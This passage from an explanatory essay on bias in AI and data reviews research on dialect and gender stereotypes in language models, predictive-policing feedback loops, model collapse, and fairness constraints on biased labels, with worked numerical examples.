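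Dialect also changed the models' decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was the defendant's tweet, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For a defendant guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. No court decides cases this way, so these figures don't measure how much dialect would matter in a full case file. Tests with Appalachian English and garbled text indicated that a general penalty for unusual English could not explain the pattern.

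A follow-up suggests that newer models may show less of this, or may show it less openly. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) tested Claude Haiku, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini on 15 matched pairs of sentences. Asked how likely the speaker was to get into trouble, the models typically answered "unlikely" for 14 or 15 of the 15 sentences in either dialect. But the models, especially Claude Haiku and Llama, still inferred from African American English that the speaker had little formal education or was working class. Fifteen pairs is a small sample, and Hofmann and colleagues measured the probabilities behind a model's answers, which can shift even when the final answer stays the same.

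Stereotypes about age are easier to check against facts than stereotypes about character. US census data show no clear difference between the ages of working men and women. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, and found that women looked younger than men in every collection. Among celebrities whose real ages were known, women were on average 6.5 years younger than men in pictures from the film database IMDb and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. Those pictures may accurately show whom the entertainment industry promotes, but a program trained on them could still learn a misleading idea of what an accountant looks like.

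The same pattern appeared in text. Guilbeault and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, an open model from 2019, to score 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", on one scale from female to male and another from young to old. The two scores correlated at 0.87, and eight other language models showed similar patterns. They also had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for people with male or female names in 54 occupations. In these résumés, the women were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience. When ChatGPT then scored the résumés out of 100, older applicants scored higher, and older men gained most from their age. The effect was small, at roughly 0.4 points for ten years, and among young applicants it favoured women over men.

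People pick up the pattern too. In an experiment with 459 Americans, some searched Google for pictures of occupations and uploaded one for each. Those who uploaded a picture of a woman estimated the average age in that occupation as 5.5 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man. Participants chose their own pictures, so part of this gap may reflect beliefs they already had. But those who uploaded pictures of women guessed lower than a control group who already thought of the occupation as mostly female. If such beliefs affect what people write and post, future training data will contain them.

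### Tracing a stereotype to its text

None of these experiments on models shows where the associations came from. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that web corpora carry contempt for African American English, for instance in posts that parody it, and that developers filter out open racism but overlook this kind. But they did not trace the model's associations to particular text. Guilbeault and colleagues leave the cause open, and mention as one possibility that Reddit users and Wikipedia editors are mostly men. *StereoTales* (2026) found that 12 of 23 models linked being Jewish with working in finance, and that a quarter of the harmful associations it identified appeared in at least half the models. The models came from ten providers, and the paper infers that shared pretraining data and similar later training are the likely source. That is plausible, but we cannot distinguish between these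 two causes from agreement between models.

Researchers can compare a model's output directly with its training data when that data is public. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) used OLMo 7B and its corpus, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the male and female words in sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and "homemaker" had the highest female share, at 85%. Women made up a smaller share in the corpus than in the actual workforce. The researchers then had the model and two later versions of it complete sentences or answer questions about the same occupations, and collected more than three million responses. The proportions of men and women in the pretrained model's responses were close to those in the corpus, but women were slightly rarer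 in the responses.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines when such links form. Its tests use pairs of sentences like "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". A model's bias score is the share of pairs in which it assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference. In one small model, the score on one test rose from 46% before training to 58% after 20,000 steps, a tiny part of the whole run, and then changed little.

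For each pair they also measured how often the words occurred near each other in samples of the model's training corpus. They used pointwise mutual information, log₂[P(u, v) / (P(u) P(v))], where P(u, v) is the probability that the words u and v occur close together. If "lazy" occurs near "Italy" four times as often as chance would predict, the measure is 2. If "diligent" occurs near "Italy" twice as often as chance would predict, it is 1, and the corpus favours the stereotype by 1. The more strongly the corpus favoured the stereotype in a pair, the more strongly the model tended to favour it too, even after the researchers allowed for word frequency and sentence length. This correlation was absent before training and significant from step 2,000 on. The models had learned only from the corpus by then, so it is the most likely source of the preference.

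Identifying which part of a corpus is responsible is much harder. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their training data. Removing Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50% on both of their tests, but moved race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the top 10% of documents by a quality filter raised the overall score on one test by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another. Chance could account for changes of this size. In a separate comparison of ten smaller models trained on the same data, changing the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its data, spread overall scores on that test across 3.9 points. Researchers would need to train several models on each dataset to separate the effect of the data from chance.

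*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) separated the effects of pretraining, later training data and randomness on language models' cognitive biases, and found that pretraining mattered most. This may not hold for social stereotypes, some of which are not explained by the data that researchers have checked.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had the newer OLMo 3 write stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying the workers' sex. After the first stage of training on example answers, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times those of the pretrained model. By the last stage they were 3.1 times as high, enough to turn a 50% chance into 76%. The 2.1 million example answers contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, a difference Gadhia and colleagues judge too small to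 explain the shift. For most of the 15 occupations, the examples mentioned men more often than women, so someone auditing them for stereotypes would have predicted a shift toward men.

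## When biased data does and does not produce a biased model

The shift towards women in OLMo 3's stories fits poorly with the saying "bias in, bias out", which implies that a model trained on prejudiced data must be prejudiced. Lawyers have taken this danger seriously since Barocas and Selbst, and Sandra Mayson used the saying as the title of an article on prediction. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) tested the saying with a mathematical model and found that, in some cases, the more prejudiced the people who produced the data, the more the model trained on it favours the group they mistreated.

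### Police searches and missing answers

Police find out whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband only by searching, so their records don't show whether the people they didn't search were carrying any. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it is common. Banks learn only whether the people they lent to repay, and employers see only the work of the people they hired.

In Rambachan and Roth's model, an officer sees some facts that are recorded, such as the pedestrian's race and age and the time and place, and others that are not, such as nervous behaviour. The officer uses all of them to estimate the probability p that the person is carrying contraband. The officer gains 1 by finding contraband and loses c by searching, so an unprejudiced officer searches when p ≥ c. A prejudiced officer gets an extra payoff τ from searching a Black pedestrian, and so searches when p ≥ c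 − τ. Economists call this taste-based discrimination. The larger τ is, the weaker the evidence on which the officer will search a Black pedestrian.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have identical records. In each group, 500 people behave in a way that indicates a 40% chance of carrying contraband and 500 in a way that indicates a 10% chance, so the true rate is 25% in both. If c is 0.3, officers search only the 500 people in group A with a 40% chance. They are prejudiced against group B, with a τ of 0.25, so they search anyone in B whose chance is at least 5%, which is everyone. They find contraband on 200 of the 500 people they search in A and on 250 of the 1,000 in B.

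A model trained on the results of these searches predicts a 40% chance of carrying contraband for A and 25% for B. If the police searched everyone whose predicted chance was at least 30%, they would search all of A and nobody in B, although the groups are equally likely to carry contraband. The model overestimates the chance for A because the data leave out the less suspicious half of that group, while its prediction for B is correct because officers searched B indiscriminately.

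The result changes if the model learns a different label from the same officers:

| What the model learns to predict | Group A | Group B (over-searched) | Officers' bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband, among people searched | 40% | 25% | Reversed |
| Whether officers search the person | 50% | 100% | Inherited |
| Contraband, counting unsearched people as innocent | 20% | 25% | Inherited |

Rambachan and Roth prove that the direction of each effect holds generally in their model. A model trained on the second label imitates the officers, as Franglen's program imitated the panel at St George's and Amazon's tool may have imitated past hiring. The third label is common in some medical applications, where it would mean treating an untested patient as healthy.

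The proof of the reversal is short. Take people with the same file, let μ be the share of them who carry contraband, and let v be the amount by which a person's behaviour raises or lowers the officer's estimate, so that p = μ + v. Officers search members of the disfavoured group when v ≥ c − τ − μ. The model cannot see v, so it learns

μ + E[v | v ≥ c − τ − μ],

the true rate plus the average v of the people searched. More prejudice lowers the bar, lets in people with a lower v and so lowers the average. In group A, everyone searched has a v of 15 points. In group B, v averages zero.

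"Reversal" slightly overstates this. Because v averages zero across everyone with the same file, the prediction can never fall below μ, so even extreme prejudice only brings the figure for group B down to its true value. The model favours B compared with A, and compared with the 40% it would have predicted for B if officers had treated both groups alike. Rambachan and Roth take no position on whether such a model is fair. They claim only that if it is unfair to Black pedestrians, a model trained on the searches of unprejudiced officers would be more unfair to them.

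Deleting race from the data may not stop the reversal. If the remaining data fully determine a person's race, the predictions stay the same. If they only partly predict it, the gap between the groups can grow or shrink.

Rambachan and Roth also ran a simulation on records of New York's Stop, Question and Frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. They used the searches of Black and non-Hispanic white pedestrians, and hid from the model the reason the officer gave for each stop, such as "carrying a suspicious object". To imitate officers with different levels of prejudice, they deleted half the searches in different ways, so that Black pedestrians made up between 80% and 95% of those that remained. As the simulated prejudice grew, the model that predicted search results put fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half of the population, while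 models trained on the other two labels put more there. The simulation shows that the effect can occur in real records and finite samples, but not that New York officers decide this way, because the deletions followed the theory's own rule.

### When the reversal fails

The reversal depends on officers truthfully recording what they find. If they plant drugs on Black pedestrians or ignore the drugs white pedestrians carry, the label is wrong and the theorem no longer applies.

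This matters even more in hiring. A manager who demands more of Black applicants will hire fewer of them, but those hired will tend to be better in ways the file doesn't show. A model trained on employees' performance will then rate Black applicants higher than it would have if the manager had been fair. But the same manager may also write the performance reviews. Suppose the higher bar raises Black employees' average performance by 5 points, but the manager's reviews take off 8. The model will then rate Black applicants 3 points lower than it would have under a fair manager. The hospital software doesn't fit the theory for a different reason, which is that the hospital knew every patient's costs, so there were no missing answers to produce a reversal.

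Rambachan and Roth also assume that the data scientist does not correct for the missing outcomes. They add that their conclusions might differ if the discrimination came from stereotypes or from judging one group less accurately than another. Their result therefore refutes the saying as a general law, but does not establish how many real systems are exceptions.

A firm that acquires prejudiced hiring records may care more about a model's profits than about which group it favours. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) compares two models for screening applicants from a disadvantaged group. One predicts whether an applicant is qualified, using only data on the people a past manager hired, and the other predicts whether that manager would have hired the applicant. The first model is more profitable until past prejudice reaches a certain level, at which the two are equally profitable.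 Beyond that level, the model that copies the manager is more profitable.

The reason is that a very prejudiced manager hired only outstanding members of the group. The model of qualification learns from them that almost everyone in the group is qualified, so the firm hires too many people who are not. In Jin's simulations, half the applicants are qualified, a good hire earns 5 and a bad one costs 6, so hiring everyone loses 0.5 per applicant. The model that copies an extremely prejudiced manager hires nobody and loses nothing. Avoiding a loss is a poor standard of success, and a firm could look for a third method. The theorem also requires that hiring the average applicant loses money, and it rests on an assumption about the applicants on whom the models disagree, which Jin checks in simulations but does not prove in general. Still, a profit-seeking firm with only these two options would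 repeat the discrimination where it had been worst.

### Patrols that follow their own records

In the example so far, the officers have produced the data only once. If police use a model's predictions to decide where to patrol, each prediction affects the next day's records, and a small error can grow.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) examined this possibility with data from Oakland, California. In 2010, two largely non-white and poor areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas around them. Yet a national health survey, combined with a statistical model of the city's residents, suggested that the rate of drug use was similar across Oakland. They then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a large American vendor of crime-forecasting software, on the police records for each day of 2011. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. It would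 have directed police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were roughly equal. When they assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, the gap between the predicted crime rate in those places and the rate elsewhere kept growing.

Critics can object that people do not always use drugs where they live. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), from Lum's organisation, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), answers that roughly 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the feedback does not depend on the drug estimates, since even representative data would become unrepresentative once patrols followed the algorithm. PredPol's reply that its software doesn't use race is a weak defence in a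 city where location reveals so much about race. A better reason for caution is that the study did not involve PredPol's actual predictions for any police force, as the technology news site The Markup (2021) points out. Vendors keep most predictive policing models secret, and *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) notes that it is unclear whether any system in use learns from arrests.

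*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models such a loop as an urn in which red balls stand for crimes recorded in area A and black balls for crimes recorded in area B. Each day the city's only officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of that colour. When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run division of patrols depends on luck and on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start, so the officer never learns that the rates are equal.

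When the rates differ even slightly, one area ends up with all the patrols. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If patrols start evenly divided, B produces 11/21 of the new records, or 52.4%, which is also its correct share of patrols. But once B makes up 52.4% of the urn, it gets 52.4% of the patrols and produces 54.8% of the new records. B's share of new records always exceeds its share of the urn, so its share of the urn climbs towards 100%.

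The urn and the model of police searches both start from incomplete records, but they lead to opposite results because their labels differ. The model trained on search results learns how often a search succeeds, whereas PredPol's algorithm learns how many crimes the police have on record in each place. On a street without police, the algorithm therefore treats any crime that residents don't report as if it hadn't happened. This is the same mistake as counting unsearched people as innocent, and it is repeated every day.

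Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data for how often police visit each area. If the software sends officers to one of two areas 90% of the time, the police would discard 90% of the crimes they find there before updating the data, and 10% of those they find in the other area. In simulations using the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents, the correct share of patrols for the busier area was 56.7%. Its simulated share drifted to 100% without the correction and settled near 56.7% with it.

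Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reports and discoveries count equally, the formula Ensign and colleagues derive gives the busier area about 60% of the patrols instead of the correct 56.7%, which is a limited error rather than a runaway one. In their simulations of PredPol's own algorithm, though, the predictions remained vulnerable to the loop even with many reports. The calculations also assume that reports and discoveries follow the true crime rate. Lum and Isaac note that willingness to report crime depends partly on trust in the police, which varies between neighbourhoods, and Ensign and colleagues accept that their remedy might not work if reports are skewed in this way. Anyone correcting such data needs either to know how the police collected it or to decide what it would have looked like without bias.

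### Models that exaggerate, and people who copy them

A model can also exaggerate a bias in a single round of training. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

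The jump came from inconsistent labels. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on correct labels and switched just enough of them to make 53% "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of them "more sad", it classified every set as more sad. Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so the best strategy is to always give the more common answer, which is right 53% of the time. The exaggeration depends on forcing a choice between two answers. A network that reported a probability of 53% would have matched its data. Similarly, a language model that has learned a 90% probability of "she" after "the nurse said that" will write "she" every time if it always picks the most likely word.

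*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that language models typically exaggerate the biases in their training data and add new ones, such as a preference for text written by language models. Evidence from OLMo 7B suggests that the first claim is too broad for occupational stereotypes, because the model's proportions of men and women in occupations were close to those in its training data.

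Glickman and Sharot then had 50 new people judge sets of faces and showed them the network's answer only after each judgment. Before seeing any of the network's answers, participants answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last block of trials, they did so 61.4% of the time. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such change. Participants' beliefs about the source explained part of the difference. When Glickman and Sharot told people that the network's answers came from a human, the figure rose only to 55.3%.

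They found a smaller effect with a social stereotype. When Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, made pictures of a "financial manager", 85% showed white men, although men of all races hold 44.3% of these jobs in the United States. After viewing such pictures, participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. A control group who saw abstract patterns showed no significant change. How long the effect lasts is unknown. Accurate systems can instead improve people's judgment. In a task about moving dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm reduced their own average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

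### Models trained on model output

Language models now learn from other models' writing as well as from people's. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 about one in four web pages open to automated collection contained text that AI had written or edited.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested how training a model on its own output affects gender bias. They first trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. Then, in five rounds, they gave the model the opening words of each biography, had it write the rest, and trained it on the results. After each round, they had it choose a person's profession from two options. They measured the difference between its accuracy for men and for women in each profession, then combined these differences into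 one score.

That score was 13.2 points after the model trained on the human biographies, and it rose to 19.4 after five rounds of training on the model's own text. Another copy, which kept training on the human text, ended at 12.6, so repeated training alone does not explain the rise. A third version, which restarted from an earlier model each round, reached 17.9. But the figures are erratic. When the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the score climbed to 18.8 in the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. In that version, the model recognised male nurses less often than female nurses, and this gap grew from 9 to 29 points. The gap for professors, which favoured men, shrank from 22 to 4.

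*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) is more reassuring. It finds that when researchers deliberately gave a model a trait, repeated training on model output mostly preserved or weakened it. When each round trains a fresh model to imitate the last, part of the trait is lost in the copying. Some runs did amplify the trait, but changing the random seed generally removed the effect, and it tended to come with a collapse into repeated fragments or strings of emoji, which a developer would notice. Proskurina and colleagues, however, saw the gender gap in their model widen in the first round, before its score on a general knowledge test had dropped noticeably, so a developer watching only for collapse could miss it. But their model was tiny by current standards, and every biography in its later training data was at least partly text the model had generated. A developer who trains on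 the open web still gets a large share of human writing, and they cite earlier research in which keeping enough human data prevented or reduced collapse. They did not test whether it would also limit the gender gap.

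## The view that bias is error

The simplest reason to remove social bias from data is that biased data describes people wrongly. The panel at St George's rated women and minority applicants below their merits, and the hospital software treated low spending on Black patients as a sign of good health. A medical school that corrected the first error would admit better students, and a hospital that corrected the second would find more of its sickest patients. On this view, the same correction improves both fairness and accuracy, so even an institution that cared only about accuracy would have a reason to make it.

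Many researchers have assumed instead that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. They usually measure accuracy on records the model has not seen, but these come from the same source as the training data. Suppose that 250 of 500 applicants are qualified and reviewers recognised only 200 of them. A model that picks all 250 differs from the reviewers' decisions in 50 cases and scores 90%, while a model that repeats their mistakes scores 100%. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes earlier work which concluded that the trade-off is illusory when the test data is as biased as the training data. With simulated fair labels, fairness and accuracy rose together. But a simulation cannot show that real labels are wrong in the way its designers assumed.

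### Property taxes

American property tax records allow a better test, because they can be checked against sale prices, which do not come from the people who made the records. County assessors estimate what each home would sell for, and owners pay tax in proportion to the estimate. An assessor who knows little about a home tends to guess close to the local average. Suppose an assessor values a $100,000 home at $150,000 and a $300,000 home at $250,000. With a 1% tax, the owner of the cheaper home pays $1,500, or 1.5% of its real value, while the other owner pays $2,500, or about 0.8%.

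Economists call such a tax regressive. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, used 26 million sales to study assessments across the United States and found them regressive in 98% of counties. For 2,059 counties, they built one model that used three facts about each home and another that used all available facts. The extra facts significantly changed both accuracy and fairness in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. In another test, they added census data about the neighbourhood to counties' existing assessments. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of those. Assessed values also fell, on average, in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black.

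These results depend partly on how Smith and colleagues define fairness. They count an assessment as unfair if its errors fall more heavily on the owners of cheap homes, so a perfectly accurate assessment is also perfectly fair. Even by this definition, a gain in accuracy can make a tax less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Appeals correct real overestimates, but mostly for wealthier owners, so the assessments can become both more accurate and more regressive.

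### Recovering the best rule from biased labels

Universities and employers seldom have anything as useful as a sale price, and may have only the biased labels. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a fairness constraint can sometimes lead a learning program to the best rule even with such labels. They imagine an advantaged group A, whose data is correct, and a disadvantaged group B. They assume that the best possible rule based on the recorded facts accepts the same share of each group and is wrong equally often about each. Some members of B are missing from the data, and reviewers have labelled some of its qualified members as unqualified.

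Suppose group A has 600 people and group B has 200, and the best rule accepts half of each group and is wrong about 20% of people. Of the 100 members of B it accepts, 80 are qualified. If reviewers mislabel 40% of B's qualified members as unqualified, 48 of these 100 will be labelled qualified and 52 unqualified. A program that minimises errors on the data will reject all 100, because accepting them would count as 52 errors and rejecting them as 48. It will also reject the rest of B, few of whom are labelled qualified.

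Under a constraint called equal opportunity, the program must accept the same share of the people labelled qualified in each group. If it rejects everyone in B, it must also reject everyone in A. That would remove four apparent errors in B, but it would raise the number of errors from 60 to 240 among the 300 members of A whom the best rule accepts. The program does better by keeping the best rule, which satisfies the constraint because it accepts 80% of the people labelled qualified in each group (240 of 300 in A and 48 of 60 in B). Mislabelling reduced both of B's numbers by 40%, so their ratio did not change.

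The general result has two conditions. Let r be B's share of the population, η the best rule's error rate and ν the share of B's qualified members whom reviewers mislabel. Let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of B's qualified and unqualified members who remain in the data. The best rule makes fewer apparent errors than rejecting everyone if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0,

and fewer than accepting everyone if

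(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

In the example, the left-hand sides are 0.44 and 0.64. If B makes up at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time, both conditions hold however much data is missing or mislabelled, short of all of it. Sharma and Deshpande (2023) prove in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* that the method fails whenever either condition fails. They also extend the result to cases where the best rule is wrong more often about some people than about others.

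Similar remedies can fail on the same data. Equalised odds adds a second requirement, that the program accept the same share of the people labelled unqualified in each group. In B, this label covers some qualified people whom reviewers mislabelled. The best rule accepts most of them, so it breaks the requirement. Demographic parity requires the program to accept the same share of each whole group. If half of each group is qualified but half of B's qualified members are missing from the data, a perfect rule would break this requirement too, because it would accept only a third of the remaining members of B, compared with half of A.

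Another remedy gives more weight to B's positive labels until the overall shares match. This works when people are missing or when they are mislabelled, but can fail when both occur. Suppose 100 of 400 people in B are qualified. If 200 of the 300 unqualified people are missing and reviewers mislabel half of the qualified ones, the data contains 200 people, 50 of them labelled qualified. The share is still a quarter, so the program changes no weights, although half the qualified people have the wrong label. Blum and Stangl conclude that developers should match the remedy to the fault instead of looking for one that always works.

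All of this assumes that the two groups contain the same share of qualified people. Suppose the best rule accepted 40% of B instead of half, still with 20% errors. It would then accept only 73% of B's qualified members, compared with 80% of A's, and would violate equal opportunity even if every label were correct. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that the assumption may not be realistic everywhere. They defend it for cases such as crimes that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. They also assume that reviewers mislabel B's qualified members at random. If reviewers mostly overlooked those with foreign degrees, for example, the 80% ratio might not hold.

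### Two worlds behind one table

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, offer a way to state such assumptions openly. They distinguish a construct space, which contains people's real qualities relevant to the decision, from an observed space, which contains the records, and a decision space, which contains the outcomes. A college might want students who persevere towards a goal, but have only their answers to a survey about perseverance. Since nobody can observe the construct space, any claim that records are accurate or biased rests partly on an assumption about it.

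They describe two such assumptions, which they call worldviews. Under "what you see is what you get", the records match the construct closely. Under "we're all equal", the groups do not differ in the construct, so a gap in the records must have come from somewhere else. Suppose a college has reviewed 500 applicants from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified according to the reviewers | 250 | 200 |
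| Really qualified, if reviewers were biased | 250 | 250 |
| Really qualified, if schooling was unequal | 250 | 200 |

In the biased-reviewer world, the groups were equally qualified, but reviewers missed one in five of B's qualified members. In the unequal-schooling world, the reviewers made no mistakes, and worse schools left fewer members of B qualified. The college sees only the first row, which is the same in both worlds.

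The argument from accuracy supports raising B's figure to 250 if the reviewers were biased, but not if schooling was unequal. In the first case, a college that trusts the reviewers will turn away 50 qualified people. In the second, a college that raises the figure will accept 50 unqualified people. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* makes the same point about measurement bias and historical bias, which look very similar in the data but call for different remedies. Even if the reviewers were biased, the college has to identify the 50 qualified people they rejected, because most of B's rejected applicants are unqualified and picking 50 at random would admit mostly unqualified people.

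Friedler and colleagues show that the two worldviews also require different kinds of fairness. If the records are accurate, a college should treat people with similar records similarly, and forcing equal results on the groups would be unfair. If the groups are equal and the records distort them, the college should equalise results, and treating people with similar records similarly would discriminate. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2020) considers an employer that adjusts its model in favour of women, after which it invites women to interview but not a man with very similar qualifications. He argues that such conflicts come from unstated moral and empirical assumptions, not from rival principles. If past assessors undervalued women, a woman whose record matches the man's is probably better than her record suggests. The man's complaint is much stronger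 if the assessors were accurate.

Common statistical tests for discrimination depend on the same assumptions. In *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, Yeom and Tschantz (2018) say that a model amplifies disparity if the gap between groups in its results is larger than the gap in the construct. If the groups are equal in the construct, requiring demographic parity prevents this without ruling out a perfect model. If they differ by d, demographic parity limits accuracy, averaged over the two groups, to 1 − d/2. In the unequal-schooling world, d is 50% minus 40%, so a model that accepts equal shares of both groups can be at most 95% accurate.

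Equalised odds fits the worldview in which the records are accurate. In the biased-reviewer world, a model that copied the reviewers exactly would pass this test and still accept only 40% of B. Yeom and Tschantz reject a third test, predictive parity, under either worldview. Predictive parity requires a given prediction to be right equally often in both groups, but a model can pass while accepting almost everyone in one group and almost nobody in the other.

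Yeom and Tschantz apply demographic parity to the population and support it. Blum and Stangl also assume equal groups but prefer equal opportunity. However, they apply demographic parity to training data, from which people may be missing. In their model, the best rule does accept equal shares of the two groups in the population. If the data on B has wrong labels but nobody is missing, the rule also accepts equal shares of the two groups in the data.

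The truth may also lie between the two worlds. Yeom and Tschantz use α for the fraction of the recorded gap that is real. They allow a model a gap of at most α times the recorded one. If half of the college's ten-point gap is real, its model may have a gap of up to five points. They suggest setting α through social research and public dialogue. Research is the better guide for a factual question, such as how many qualified applicants the reviewers missed.

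But people also have to decide which construct matters. Friedler and colleagues note that a college could judge applicants by their achievement at the time of admission or by their potential at birth. They also allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups differ but the college should treat them as equal because the difference comes from circumstances beyond their control. A college in the unequal-schooling world could adopt this reading without claiming that its records are wrong about applicants' present skills. Its reason would then be moral and would not follow from the argument from accuracy.

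*Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (Dunkelau and Duong, 2022) recommends taking students' grades at face value, although it says that nobody can assume grading is unbiased. The paper considers programs that predict which students need help to graduate. The construct here is a student's final average, which is calculated from earlier grades, fair or not, so those grades accurately indicate what it will be. This is a good argument if the university wants to know who is heading for a low final average, but it would fail if the university wanted to know who was able.

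### Evidence from outside the record

More detailed records can sometimes rule out an explanation. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) gives an invented example of 63 men and 37 women with different degrees, in which 71% of the men and 27% of the women have a positive label. Every man with a doctorate has a positive label, and no man with only a bachelor's degree does. If reviewers mislabelled a fixed share of qualified or unqualified men, that share must have been zero. Two-thirds of the women with doctorates have a positive label, so reviewers could have missed at most a third of the qualified women. Correcting for this would raise the share of women with a positive label to at most 41%, so mislabelling of this kind cannot explain the whole gap.

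The same data does fit another explanation. At every level of education, the share of women with a positive label is two-thirds of the men's share. If the rate of mislabelling doesn't depend on the degree, men and women with the same degree could be equally qualified, with reviewers missing a third of the qualified women. Favier and colleagues also prove that, in their model, people missing from the data could explain any gap between groups that are really equal. Even when an explanation fits, several corrections usually fit too, and the data cannot show which is right.

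One source of outside evidence is an audit in which reviewers judge files that are identical except for a sign of group membership. Joe Collier's test of the program at St George's was a small audit of this kind. Blum and Stangl cite a well-known 2004 field experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés under names typical of white or Black Americans and found that employers discriminated against the Black names.

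Suppose the college gives its reviewers 100 matched pairs of files from qualified applicants. If they pass all 100 from A but only 80 from B, their bias is large enough to explain the whole gap. If they pass 90 from B, then about 222 members of B were really qualified, since 90% of 222 is 200, and slightly more than half of the recorded gap is real. If they pass all 100 from both groups, the reviewers are probably not the cause. But the test scores in the files could still understate B's ability, and the audit would miss this because both files in a pair have the same scores. The audit also tests today's reviewers, who may not be the people who labelled the old data.

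Researchers can check the labels against better measures of the outcome. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that papers on fairness often admit that labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias. It proposes using signal detection theory when the truth is known for some cases. This method from psychology measures separately how well people distinguish two kinds of case and how readily they say yes. For example, reviewers might recognise talent equally well in both groups but demand more of it from group B.

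The college could find out whether its reviewers were biased by admitting some of the applicants they rejected. If the reviewers were biased, 50 of the 300 members of B they rejected are qualified, so about ten of a random sample of 60 should do well. If unequal schooling explains the rejections instead, none should. This test takes up places that other applicants want, and it works only if the college marks its students fairly.

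Natural experiments, in which an event changes one possible cause of a gap and leaves the others roughly as they were, offer a third kind of evidence. If the college began to hide applicants' names from reviewers, and B's figure rose from 200 to 250 the next year with a similar pool of applicants, biased reviewing would be the likely explanation. If the gap persisted but narrowed years later, as children from newly improved schools began to apply, unequal schooling would be more likely. Other things may change in the same period, so researchers would also want to compare the college with others where the event did not happen.

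If all this evidence points to unequal schooling, the reviewers were right about all 1,000 applicants. Any change to the labels would add errors, so anyone who thinks the college should still help B needs a reason other than accuracy. The same problem arises with property taxes. Smith and colleagues point out that non-white Americans are more likely to own cheaper homes, partly because of past segregation, and a perfect assessment would record those low values exactly. The view that bias is error gives no grounds for objecting to accurate data of this kind, even when injustice produced the facts, as in Hellman's second category.

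## The view that accurate data can still be unjust to act on

If unequal schooling explains the college's gap, correcting the records cannot close it. Sandra Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that every method of prediction has this problem in an unequal society. Anyone who predicts assumes that whatever accompanied an outcome in the past will accompany it again. If the outcome was more common in one group, accurate predictions will assign it to that group more often, and acting on them carries the old inequality forward.

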